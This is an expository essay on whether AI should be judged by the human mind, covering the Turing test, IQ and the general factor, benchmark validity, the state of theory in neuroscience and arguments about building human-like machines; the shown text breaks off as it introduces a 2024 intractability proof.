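# Judging Artificial Intelligence by the Human Mind, and Measuring Intelligence Without a Human Reference

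## What it means to judge a machine by the human mind

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that take thought when people do them, such as proving a theorem or holding a conversation. Since the field began, researchers and the public have judged these machines mainly by how close they come to the human mind. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, titled a 1961 report on their General Problem Solver "GPS, A program that simulates human thought" (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024, *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*). In 2006 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson gave the field the similar-sounding goal of building machines that can do every job people do for pay.

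Building a machine that can do people's work is a different goal from building one that simulates human thought. A machine could do all paid work without simulating anybody's thought, and a faithful simulation of one person's thought might be bad at most jobs. Phrases like "human-like" and "as smart as a person" obscure several such differences. Some writers hold that the human mind is the wrong standard for machines, but it is hard to say whether they are right before separating the ways people use it.

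### Four standards

The best-known way to judge a machine by the human mind is indistinguishability, which means that people cannot tell the machine's behaviour from a person's. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed this test to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. He based it on a party game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out from their typed answers which one is the man. The man tries to mislead him and the woman tries to help. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He kept the answers typed to exclude voices and faces, since he saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average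 interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Chatbots have since reached that level in controlled trials.

A machine whose behaviour is indistinguishable from a human's may still reach its answers differently. Likeness of working requires it to reach them the way a human mind does. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) applies a version of this requirement to computer models of the brain. It calls for models that match animals in both their behaviour and their internal representations, the patterns of activity that encode what an animal sees or hears. The standard for a good match is how closely one animal's brain resembles another's. How much detail has to match is a choice, and this proposal sets most of the biology aside. Networks whose artificial neurons fire in spikes, as real neurons do, often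 predict brain activity and behaviour worse than less realistic networks.

A machine is human-level if it performs as well as people do on stated tasks, by whatever means. Nilsson's goal uses this standard. The standard must specify both the tasks and the people, because an average adult, a trained professional and the best specialist alive perform at very different levels. A recent example is *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with broad competence rather than skill in one domain. The paper aims to establish where AI systems stand relative to human cognitive capabilities, and it takes its list of key cognitive processes from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Because the list comes from research on people, it omits any processes that only machines have, though the paper acknowledges that these probably exist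 and that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines.

Finally, a machine can receive a score on a human scale, one whose units come from people. For the intelligence quotient (IQ), test designers convert raw marks so that the average person scores 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. About 2 per cent of people then score above 130. Such a score is a place in a ranking of people and has no meaning apart from them. A test for human-level performance uses people only to set a threshold, whereas a human scale uses them to define the units of every score, including the scores of systems far below or far above any person.

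Behind IQ stands the general factor, which psychologists write as *g*. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, even where the subjects had little in common. He proposed that a single general ability enters into every mental test, alongside abilities specific to each. The statistical technique for finding such a thing is factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved quantities that would account for the correlations among many scores. With one general factor, a person's score on a test (measured from the average, in units of the spread) is

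*x* = *λg* + *s*

where *g* is the person's standing on the general factor, *λ* is the test's loading, meaning how strongly the test reflects *g*, and *s* is whatever is specific to that test. If *g* is all that two tests have in common, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. In Spearman's data the loadings were 0.958 for classics and 0.882 for French, which gives 0.84; the observed correlation was 0.83. For pitch discrimination and music the product is 0.43 and the observed figure 0.40.

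Later data did not fit as well, and psychologists had to add further factors. Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern could arise without any general ability if each test drew on its own sample of many independent mental processes. Whichever explanation is right, *g* is a statistic that psychologists extract from the correlations between people's test scores. It describes how people differ, so psychologists can use it to estimate where a person stands among others but not how much of that person's mind consists of *g*. A single machine has no such standing until somebody places it in a population, and abilities that are correlated in people need not be correlated in machines.

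### One calculator, four verdicts

One of Turing's sample questions is to add 34957 to 70764. The player pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. The error looks deliberate, since Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy was to give the answers a man would naturally give, and a man does such sums slowly and sometimes gets them wrong.

If a pocket calculator took the player's place in the imitation game and the interrogator could ask only sums, it would fail on indistinguishability because it is too good. It would answer every sum correctly and at once, so the interrogator would soon know it was a machine. At a very coarse level of description, it perhaps works the way a human mind does, since both the calculator and a schoolchild carry digits from one column to the next, but under any closer description it does not. Calculators reached human-level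 performance at addition decades ago, but they score zero on any other task, such as writing a sonnet.

Ranking a calculator on a human scale gives a strange result. Suppose a psychologist has standardised a page of written sums on a large sample of people. The calculator gets full marks and ranks at the top. A child's full marks would be evidence of other abilities, since mathematics correlated 0.64 with English in Spearman's data, but the calculator's are not. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) argued more generally that the memory and number tasks in some intelligence tests, which once seemed hallmarks of human intelligence, are trivial for a machine and so do not test its intelligence. Legg and Hutter added that even chess had come down largely to brute-force search.

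People rarely misjudge calculators because they know what calculators are for. When a system writes essays and proves theorems, people can easily go from saying that it scored high on an exam to saying that it is as clever as a graduate, and then that it thinks like one. Dietrich and colleagues criticize a related confusion in AI research. They argue that "human intelligence" has no good definition, and that researchers often conflate it with human psychology in general, including motives and feelings.

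### Benchmarks and validity

People often judge AI systems by benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. Their example is GSM8K, a well-known test for language models, the programs behind chatbots. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school math word problems with short answers, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one.

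Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. GSM8K is valid to the extent that a model with a high score can reason through several steps. If the model had seen the problems and their answers during training, the score would be just as high but would be evidence of memory.

Researchers often take validity for granted. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that they mostly report benchmark results as if these were the same as capabilities. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4 per cent of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Most articles defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

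A human reference is any use of people to choose a test's tasks, set its scale, supply its answers or judge its results. Only 32.4 per cent of the articles compared models' results with a human baseline, but 38.2 per cent took material from human exams and other existing sources. Exams are written with assumptions about who will sit them, so an exam that has long worked well on people can still mislead about a machine. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Language models had trouble with large numbers, and a test made only of AIME questions would not have predicted this. Exams also seldom repeat a question in different words, but a model's answers may change when a question is slightly reworded.

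### The argument against the human standard

The argument for no longer judging machines by the human mind has five steps, and the last two are meant to follow from the first three.

1. To design a human-like mind, or to judge how like a human mind a machine is, we need a general theory of the human mind, one that explains how brains as a whole produce thought and behaviour.
2. Neuroscience has no such theory.
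3. The human mind is one point in a wide space of possible minds.
4. So AI should be assessed as its own point in that space.
5. That requires a measure without a human reference.

Dietrich and colleagues come close to premise 1, on the need for a theory. They write that people could make fire without knowing any chemistry, but that nobody can just happen to build a human-level intelligence and then take it apart to find out how people work. Their point is about building such a machine, whereas premise 1 also makes a claim about judging one, and someone might accept either claim and reject the other. The claim about judging is most natural when the question is whether a machine works like a human mind, since comparing two mechanisms seems to require some knowledge of both. The interrogator in Turing's test, by contrast, can judge a machine without any theory.

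Dietrich and colleagues say that we do not know how human intelligence works, either as an algorithm or in neurons, or even what concepts are. *What a bird's-eye view of half a million papers reveals about neuroscience*, an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, describes a map of the field with 175 clusters of research, none of them organised around a theoretical framework. In *Without a theory of intelligence*, published in August 2026, the technology writer Kevin Kelly says that we do not know how intelligence works in machines either. He expects this to change because artificial minds will let researchers run experiments that they cannot run on people, and he compares AI to the microscope, which led to germ theory.

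The space of possible minds is the set of all minds that could exist, including evolved minds, engineered minds and minds that will never exist. Kelly calls it vast, and thinks people will begin to build minds for particular purposes, such as proving mathematical theorems or managing the climate. The science writer Philip Ball, in *The Space of Possible Minds*, looks for minds in plants and bacteria as well as machines, and concludes that we should stop treating the human mind as the standard for all others. He warns that a narrower view makes people more likely to credit AI with human qualities and to regard their own thinking as a mere algorithm.

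Turing asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection "a very strong one" but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could be built to play the imitation game well. On this view, success in the game is a sufficient sign of thought, but failure leaves the question open, since a machine might fail either because it is unintelligent or because it thinks differently from a human.

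Legg and Hutter are the clearest source for the last step, the need for a measure without a human reference. They grant that intelligence tests work well on people, but call them "clearly inappropriate" for a monkey or a new learning algorithm. They reject giving separate tests, like those for children and adults, to systems that differ profoundly in speed, senses and surroundings, because the results would not be comparable. They want a single measure not tied to particular senses, environments, goals or hardware. The AI researcher François Chollet argues the opposite, that a measure of intelligence needs a human frame of reference to mean anything.

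Dietrich and colleagues accept much of the argument but not all of it. They doubt that copying human intelligence is on the path to general intelligence, and they want AI to complement people rather than replicate them. But they want machines to resemble people in one respect, by being good team players that know when to ask for help and understand the strengths and weaknesses of the human minds they work with.

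## What a general theory of the brain would be, and how far neuroscience has one

The argument against judging machines by the human mind depends on the claim that neuroscience has no general theory of the brain. Neuroscientists know a great deal about the brain, and some have proposed theories of how all of it works. Whether the claim is true therefore depends on what a general theory would have to do.

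### What a theory would have to supply

Discussions of explanation in neuroscience usually start with the vision scientist David Marr, who in 1982 separated three levels for explaining a system that processes information. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the steps it follows and the form in which it holds the information, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the steps. When a pocket calculator does a sum, the problem is addition, the steps are adding binary digits column by column and carrying, and the parts are transistors. An abacus solves the same problem by similar steps with beads on rods, so someone could know everything about the beads without knowing that the abacus adds.

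The levels also limit one another. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) observe in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that a computer needs its silicon to be chemically treated, but this treatment does not restrict which programs it can run, whereas finite memory does. They ask which details of the brain are like the silicon treatment and which are like the memory.

A general theory would have to connect the three levels for the brain as a whole. It would explain what problems brains solve when they see, remember, plan and speak, what procedures those activities share, and how neurons carry them out. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, compares what neuroscience needs with the standard model in physics and circuit theory in engineering. Circuit theory is the more helpful comparison because it gives an engineer a few laws for working out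 what any arrangement of components will do, without describing any particular radio. A theory of the brain could likewise be general while leaving out most facts about brains.

Brown thought that neuroscience had a patchwork instead, with many models for some phenomena and none for others. Later assessments are similar. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) attributes the lack of fundamental theories to the brain's exceptional complexity, and repeats the philosophers Gold and Roskies's description of the field as "theory-poor but model-rich". According to *Functional Whole-Brain Models* (2026), the field has models of the brain's machinery and models of the mind's abilities, but no principled way to connect them. For example, one model of speech and language accurately predicts brain activity during everyday conversation, but its design does not reflect the brain's biology.

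### Senden's map

Mario Senden, a computational neuroscientist at Maastricht University, made the map of neuroscience that The Transmitter described, which has 175 clusters. He collected 461,316 abstracts of articles published in 375 journals between 1999 and 2023. Software turned each abstract into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to abstracts on similar subjects, and linked each abstract to the 50 with the most similar lists. A second program split this network into groups with many links inside them. The largest cluster, with 9,155 articles, is about nerve pain, and the smallest, with 117, is about the effects of mobile phones' electromagnetic fields on the brain. Fourteen clusters deal with Alzheimer's disease.

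The lack of a cluster for any theory is weaker evidence than it looks, because many researchers test ideas such as the free energy principle and predictive coding. The method groups articles by subject, so a test of a theory of hearing tends to be grouped with other articles on hearing. A map of chemistry would probably have no cluster for the atomic theory either, because all chemists use it.

Senden's other figures are better evidence, since a theory that everyone used would appear in most clusters. He used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to assess up to 250 abstracts from each cluster, including how broad their theories were. It identified narrow accounts of single mechanisms, which Senden calls micro-theories, in 64 per cent of clusters. Only 17 per cent, about 30 clusters, contained work that used an overarching framework for brain function. In 3 per cent, about five clusters, researchers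 developed or criticised such frameworks.

These numbers are rough. A language model classified each cluster from a sample of the abstracts closest to its centre, and an abstract may not mention a theory that its authors take for granted. The percentages also give every cluster equal weight, so the 117 articles on mobile phones count as much as the 9,155 on pain. Even so, a generally accepted framework should have appeared in far more than 17 per cent of clusters.

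The map also has a gap between scales. Clusters that study cells are less likely than others to study whole brain regions or the whole brain. Senden offers two explanations. Researchers may specialise, in which case better tools and shared data could connect their work. Or the brain may work by different principles at different scales, in which case there would be no single general theory to find, and neuroscientists would do better to build several theories, each with a stated scale.

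### The microprocessor experiment

Many neuroscientists expect that more data will lead to a general theory of the brain. Brown argued against this with a fable in which neuroscientists study a computer with their usual methods. They compare 25 working computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers, and learn to diagnose the fault from a scan without learning how a computer works. Jonas and Kording (2017) tried a real version of the fable in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*

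Jonas and Kording studied the chip in a 1970s Atari games console, a close relative of the one in the Apple I. An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. A simulator built from this wiring diagram gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at each moment. Jonas and Kording could therefore record and alter any part of the simulated chip's activity, which nobody can do with a human brain. They had it start up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as if it were a behaviour of an animal.

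Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what a patient or an animal can no longer do after damage to it. Jonas and Kording applied this method to the chip. They forced one transistor at a time permanently on, started each game and checked whether the chip drew the first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference. Another 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two of them and 186 for just one.

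The chip has no Donkey Kong transistors, although by the usual reasoning a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs would be one. Its transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that any program may use, and a game can still start without a circuit that it doesn't use while starting up. Testing a fourth game would probably have produced a different list of transistors that only one game needs.

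Other standard methods did little better. An algorithm that identifies cell types from a wiring diagram found several types of transistor, though the chip physically has only one. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as neurons in the visual system respond to particular sights. Jonas and Kording examined five of these transistors and knew that none was directly related to brightness. The average activity of whole regions of the chip had rhythms like the brain's, but these were by-products of the chip's computation. One method did pick out the chip's clock signal and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but this did not explain how the chip processes information.

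Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because electrical engineering students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. It then changes the numbers in its internal stores, often using an arithmetic circuit, or writes a result back to memory, and goes on to the next instruction. This account covers all of Marr's levels, whereas the recordings covered only the lowest and didn't show which wires stand for the digits of a number. Jonas and Kording say the most obvious way better theory could have helped is by telling them that the chip has adders, because they could then have searched for groups of transistors that perform binary addition. They also wanted experiments that isolate one operation, since a game uses many at once.

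Jonas and Kording are wary of generalising from a chip to a brain. Brains may be more clearly divided into specialised areas, in which case we would learn more from damage and recordings in a brain than in a chip. But the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, its neurons are noisy, and undamaged areas can take over work from damaged ones, which should make it harder to study. The test also applied standard methods with little adaptation, and only while games were starting up. It leaves open whether better methods could derive a theory from data, but it is strong evidence that larger recordings alone will not produce one.

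### Candidate theories

There is no shortage of proposals, and predictive coding is among the most popular. On this view, higher areas of the brain constantly predict the activity of the areas below them, and the predictions cancel whatever part of the incoming signal they get right. Only the remainder, the prediction error, travels upwards, where it corrects the next prediction. In a simple version, if *x* is the incoming signal and *p* the prediction, the error is

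*e* = *x* − *p*

and the higher area revises its estimate in proportion to *πe*. Here *π* stands for precision, the brain's own estimate of how reliable the signal is. In thick fog *π* is low for vision, so a walker relies more on what they expect to see. *Predictive coding in psychopathology* treats this weighting as central to the theory's appeal, though its subtitle asks whether in psychiatry the theory gives a mechanism or only a new way of describing symptoms.

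Some researchers regard predictive coding as a full general theory of the brain. *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability* presents it as able to explain cognition in all domains, from early perception to social interactions. There is evidence for parts of the theory. *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions* reports that some neurons respond when a sound is missing from a regular sequence, so they cannot be responding to the sound itself. These neurons signal when there is less input than predicted. In Marr's terms, predictive coding supplies a procedure, but researchers have not agreed on its implementation. *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model* notes that they still disagree about which neurons and connections would carry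 it out, and that there is limited evidence for separate groups of prediction neurons and error neurons.

Brette (2026), in *Predictive coding is not a theory of anticipation*, also questions whether predictive coding addresses the right problem. His examples of anticipation are a person who takes an umbrella because the sky is cloudy and a bacterium that loosens its chromosome shortly before dawn, when it will need its genes. Both prepare for something that has not happened yet, whereas a circuit could cancel its present input without preparing for anything.

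The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is broader still. As Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff recount, it began as an attempt at a unified theory of brain function, and its proponents later extended it to all living organisms. It holds that such systems minimise a quantity called variational free energy. Suppose a system receives an input *o* and has an internal model of the causes *s* that might lie behind it, and let *q*(*s*) be its current guess about those causes. Then the free energy is

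*F* = *D*[*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s*|*o*)] − ln *p*(*o*)

*D* measures how far the guess is from what the model implies, given the input. It is zero when they match and never negative. The last term measures surprise, which is large when the model gave the input a low probability. A system can therefore lower *F* by improving its guess, which corresponds to perception, or by acting to get the inputs it expects, as a cold person does by moving closer to a fire.

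Critics say the free energy principle fits everything and so explains nothing. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* argues that it offers no mechanisms, renames ordinary feedback control and counts every possible outcome as support. Its defenders reply that it is a principle and was never open to refutation. *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) describes how they usually compare it to the principle of least action in physics, according to which all motion minimises a certain mathematical quantity. To get a prediction from least action, physicists must first specify a function, the Lagrangian, for the particular system they are studying.

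If the analogy holds, the free energy principle can't be refuted, but it also isn't a theory of the brain. Such a theory would still have to specify what internal model the brain has and how neurons embody it, which neuroscience can't yet do. Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, thinks that both the praise and the criticism of the principle have been largely mistaken. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes objects to a grand theory of the whole brain that covers even the circuit that regulates the heart rate. He doesn't object to the hypothesis that the cortex and thalamus process sensory input by approximate Bayesian inference (updating probabilities in light of evidence), because that hypothesis could turn out false.

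Scientists disagree about whether a theory must be open to refutation to be useful, as four researchers debate in The Transmitter's *Must a theory be falsifiable to contribute to good science?*. But a theory that explains why people think as they do has to rule out some ways of thinking. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes this point about Centaur, a language model that its makers trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments and presented as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Centaur has no explicit mechanism, and it could reproduce behaviour that no person would show. Soar and ACT-R, two older computer models of the mind, specify particular mechanisms and so cannot fit just any data. They are unified theories of a kind, although they explain much less about neurons than about thinking.

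Rival theories seldom face the same experiment, but two theories of consciousness have. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a brain network broadcasts it widely, in a burst of activity called ignition. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important in this network. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and places it mainly towards the back of the cortex. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested both theories together in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Proponents of the two theories and neutral researchers agreed beforehand on the predictions and on what would count as failure. The neutral teams then recorded brain activity in 256 people, 34 of them with electrodes inside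 the skull, as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

Workspace theory predicted ignition in the prefrontal cortex both when a picture appeared and when it disappeared. Many prefrontal electrodes responded to its appearance, but none of the 655 showed both predicted responses. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the picture lasted, and the synchrony was brief. But those areas did hold information about whether a picture showed a face or an object for roughly as long as it was visible, as integrated information theory predicted, and the prefrontal cortex also carried such information, as workspace theory predicted.

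Ferrante and colleagues gave no verdict. They had tested the theories' claims about which brain areas matter, so a proponent could change those claims and keep the mathematical core. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* attributes the lack of a verdict to the measurements as well as the theories. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. According to PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, a 2022 review listed 22 theories based in the biology of the brain, and a looser count in 2024 passed 200. Even a clearly successful theory of consciousness would not explain how people plan a journey or understand a sentence.

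### Theories that work for single functions

For some functions, neuroscience already has theories that cover all three of Marr's levels. One of Whittington and Dorrell's examples is path integration, the simple problem of tracking one's position or heading by summing one's own velocity over time. The standard model for heading is a ring of neurons, each of which stands for one direction. A single bump of activity stays still on the ring while the animal faces the same way and moves around it as the animal turns, so the bump's position is a running total of the turns. Researchers have found this kind of circuit in flies, and artificial networks trained on path integration develop the same mechanism.

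Learning from reward is a similar success. A computer scientist's rule for learning to predict reward uses the error

*δ* = *r* + *γV′* − *V*

where *r* is the reward that has just arrived, *V* is the future reward the learner expected a moment ago and *V′* is what it expects now. The factor *γ*, a little below 1, discounts later rewards. Neurons that release dopamine behave much like *δ*. When a monkey gets unexpected juice, they fire. Once it has learned that a light comes before the juice, they fire at the light and no longer at the juice, and if the juice then fails to come, their firing drops below its usual level. Here the rule came from one field and its physical counterpart from another, so a neuroscientist with the rule in hand knew what to look for, as Jonas and Kording would have done with adders.

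These models leave out nearly all the biology, including spikes, ion channels and supporting cells, and keep only simple units with connections of varying strength. Whittington and Dorrell conclude that a few facts may largely determine the brain's procedures. They stress that neurons cannot fire at a negative rate and that firing uses energy. Together these facts favour an arrangement in which each neuron codes for one thing, as many neurons in the brain's navigation system do. If Whittington and Dorrell are right, a general theory might be a short list of such constraints combined with a description of each task.

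For now this is a research programme, and Whittington and Dorrell call their thesis "a long way from substantiated". Their successes are on tasks that one can define in a line. In vision, they concede, researchers do not know the procedure and often do not even know the task. Language also lacks a precise description. Neuroscience has good theories of parts of the brain, but the premise that it has no general theory still holds. It cannot yet explain much of what people have in mind when they compare a machine with a human being.

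### Whether anyone could understand the whole

Some researchers doubt that it is useful to say "we do not understand the brain". The psychologist Tal Yarkoni argues in *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?* that neuroscientists collectively know a great deal, but mistake the limits of one person's understanding for the limits of the field's. He supposes that we now know a thousandth of what there is to know. To learn the rest in 200 years, our knowledge would have to grow by only 3.5 per cent a year, which he finds easy to believe. But no single person could absorb all of that knowledge, so neuroscientists in 2118 would still say that they did not understand the brain. They might even spend money on questions the field had already answered.

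Yarkoni's main example is the default mode network, a set of brain regions that become more active when people rest and let their minds wander. Most researchers who study it say its function is unknown. Yarkoni replies that we know it supports, roughly, the sort of thinking people do when left alone, such as remembering their past and worrying about the week ahead, and he thinks it has no deeper single function. He compares the network with the general factor *g*, which he explains as Thomson did. He also imagines a superintelligent machine explaining to a neuroscientist how it works. The neuroscientist keeps asking for the core principle, and the machine keeps answering that there is none of the kind he wants, only thousands of interacting constraints, too many for him to hold in mind.

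Yarkoni thinks neuroscience may never have a general theory, if a theory has to be compact enough for one person to grasp. Jonas and Kording see the same risk. If the brain is simple, somebody will eventually guess the right model and tests will confirm it, but if it is not, guessing and testing may never find it. The compact basic laws of physics don't settle whether the brain is simple, because the behaviour of the weather or of a living cell follows from those laws only through an enormous amount of detail.

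Mark Humphries goes further in The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience* and doubts that full understanding is possible. Full understanding would require that there is a finite amount to know about the brain, that we can get at it, and that we can understand it. On the first condition, he cites the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that every good explanation raises a new question about why its details are as they are, so problems never run out. On the second, he imagines that explaining behaviour required using light to record and stimulate a large share of the brain's neurons at once. Because tissue scatters light, seeing so many cells would take enough light to heat the brain and change the activity being studied. On the third, the philosopher Colin McGinn held that human minds may be unable to grasp the concepts that would explain consciousness, as an armadillo's mind is unable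 to grasp mathematics.

Humphries then multiplies the probabilities of the three conditions. If each is 0.79, the probability that all three hold is 0.79³, or about 0.49, so failure is more likely than success. The 0.79 is an illustration, not an estimate, and using 0.9 instead would give about 0.73. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the conditions are independent or each probability is conditional on the earlier conditions holding.

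A more serious difficulty is that Humphries is discussing complete understanding, which is much more than a general theory. Deutsch's argument applies to every science, and physics has fundamental theories even though it still has unsolved problems. A general theory of the brain would not require recording every neuron, just as circuit theory does not require measuring every radio. Humphries gives good reasons to expect that neuroscience will never be finished, but they are weaker reasons to think that it will never have a general theory. Consciousness may be an exception, because McGinn's objection concerns the theory itself.

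Humphries does offer a more modest goal, which is to predict behaviour from brain activity, and the effects of treatments on both, well enough to repair a brain when something goes wrong. Neuroscientists would then be like the researchers in Brown's fable, who could spot a broken disk controller without knowing how a computer works. Humphries is encouraged by the past decade of AI, in which prediction has advanced much further than understanding, though whether engineers could build a human-like mind with prediction but little understanding is a separate question.

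## Whether a human-like mind can be made without a theory of the brain

The first premise of the argument against the human standard is that designing or judging a human-like mind requires a general theory of the mind. This premise combines three claims about what people cannot do without such a theory: they cannot design a human-like mind, they cannot produce one by training a machine on records of human behaviour (which is largely how companies make language models), and they cannot check whether a mind is human-like even if somebody makes one. Different evidence bears on each claim.

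### Designing, copying and training

Designing a machine, in the strict sense, means working out its parts from an account of what each part has to do. A calculator's designer includes an adder because calculators have to add. It is therefore close to true by definition that designing a human-like mind requires an account of what the parts of the human mind do. Neuroscience has such accounts for only a few functions. The builders of Soar and ACT-R worked from partial theories. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, judge that these efforts clarified the structure of cognition but did not lead to general-purpose systems.

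Copying something takes less knowledge than designing it. A scribe who knows no Greek can copy a Greek manuscript if he can tell the letters from the stains. Whole brain emulation would copy a brain by running a computer model detailed enough to do what the brain does. The simulated Atari chip that Jonas and Kording studied is a small success of this kind. It runs Donkey Kong even if nobody knows which transistors form the adders, though its makers had to know what a transistor does. To emulate a brain, people would have to know how each of its hundreds of types of neuron behaves, and which of its chemical and electrical details affect what it does. Nobody knows this yet, but it is not a general theory of the brain, and a successful emulation might teach its makers little about how people think.

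The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) points out in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that there is no generic brain, so an emulation would have to copy a particular person's brain. It would probably also include the parts that control heartbeat and breathing, which few people think of as part of an intelligent machine.

Training an artificial neural network takes little knowledge of the brain. Developers choose the network's general layout, a goal such as predicting the next word, and a huge body of text, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the network until it does well. Nobody has to specify how to reason or what a sentence means. Research on nervous systems did inspire several kinds of network, as Donoso (2026) recounts in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, but such inspiration falls far short of a theory of the brain. *NeuroAI and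 Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, credits large language models with human or superhuman performance on diverse language tasks, but adds that they differ significantly from brains in how they implement their abilities. So people can build a machine that performs at human level on many tasks without a theory of the brain, but that does not make the machine human-like in how it works.

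### Birds and aircraft

Rapaport quotes a 1977 remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." People have used this comparison since the field's early years, and it does show that engineers can match what a natural system does without knowing how the system does it. The Wright brothers chose the shape of their wings by testing small models in a wind tunnel, and gaps in the study of birds did not delay them.

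But an aeroplane is not much like a bird. It cannot perch on a twig or find its own food, and anyone who wanted to build an artificial swallow would have to learn about feathers. The comparison supports the view that people can build a human-level machine without a theory of the brain, but not that they can build a human-like one that way.

Flight is also easy to recognise. Everyone on the beach could see whether the Wrights' machine had left the ground without comparing it to a bird. Thinking has no such obvious sign, which is partly why Turing used a human player in his test.

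Aircraft designers eventually had a theory of air rather than of birds, and it explains lift for a wing of any material. The equivalent for AI would be a theory of intelligence that covers both brains and machines, which nobody has. Its absence need not stop engineers. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* observes that the steam engine came before thermodynamics. But without such a theory, engineers can't say in advance what their next machine will be able to do.

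Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that a general intelligence needs a body, partly because the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have one. They may be right, but those examples are weak evidence. Before people built flying machines, everything that flew under its own power flapped its wings, and flapping turned out not to be necessary for flight.

### The claim that no method can work

In their 2023 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith go much further than premise 1, holding that human-level machine intelligence is impossible in the way a perpetual motion machine is. Rapaport reconstructs their argument as follows. The human brain is a complex system. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour, and nobody can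 model a complex system in that way.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends on their definition of a complex system. Such a system's behaviour depends on much more of its past than the last step or two, and averaging over time and space loses information about it. They conclude that no predictive model will fit the data it produces, and that even an approximate model will diverge exponentially from reality.

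Rapaport answers that "cannot" may mean either that mathematicians have no method at present or that there could never be one. To establish the second, Landgrebe and Smith would need a proof like Turing's for the halting problem, which shows that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop. They cite that result as an example of what they mean by impossibility but offer no such proof of their own. Instead they refer repeatedly to "existing" or "available" mathematics, and to great physicists who doubted that a revolution in mathematics would come. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

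Rapaport also rejects the step about emulation. He says one system simulates another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, by any method, and emulates it if it also uses the same method. Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion depends on emulation, but most AI researchers want only simulation, and a rough one would do. People vary widely in intelligence, so a machine only needs to fall somewhere within the human range. People also act on incomplete models of the world and make mistakes, so there is no reason to demand that a machine be perfect. Rapaport thinks self-driving cars should be judged by whether serious accidents become fewer, not by whether they stop.

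The argument about exponential error would rule out an exact forecast of one person's life, but a human-like mind does not require one. A weather model moves away from the actual weather within a couple of weeks, but it still produces plausible weather. Similarly, an emulation of a particular woman's brain would soon do things that she does not do, but it could still be a human-like mind.

Landgrebe and Smith also thought it impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. That judgement now looks wrong, and Rapaport granted in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably could respond this way, though he denied that it understood what it wrote.

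### A theorem about learning from people

A more exact argument against training comes from cognitive science. In 2024 a group led by Iris van Rooij of Radboud University published a mathematical proof that building human-like or human-level AI by learning from human data is intractable. A computer could solve an intractable problem in principle, but the time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that large cases can't be solved in practice.

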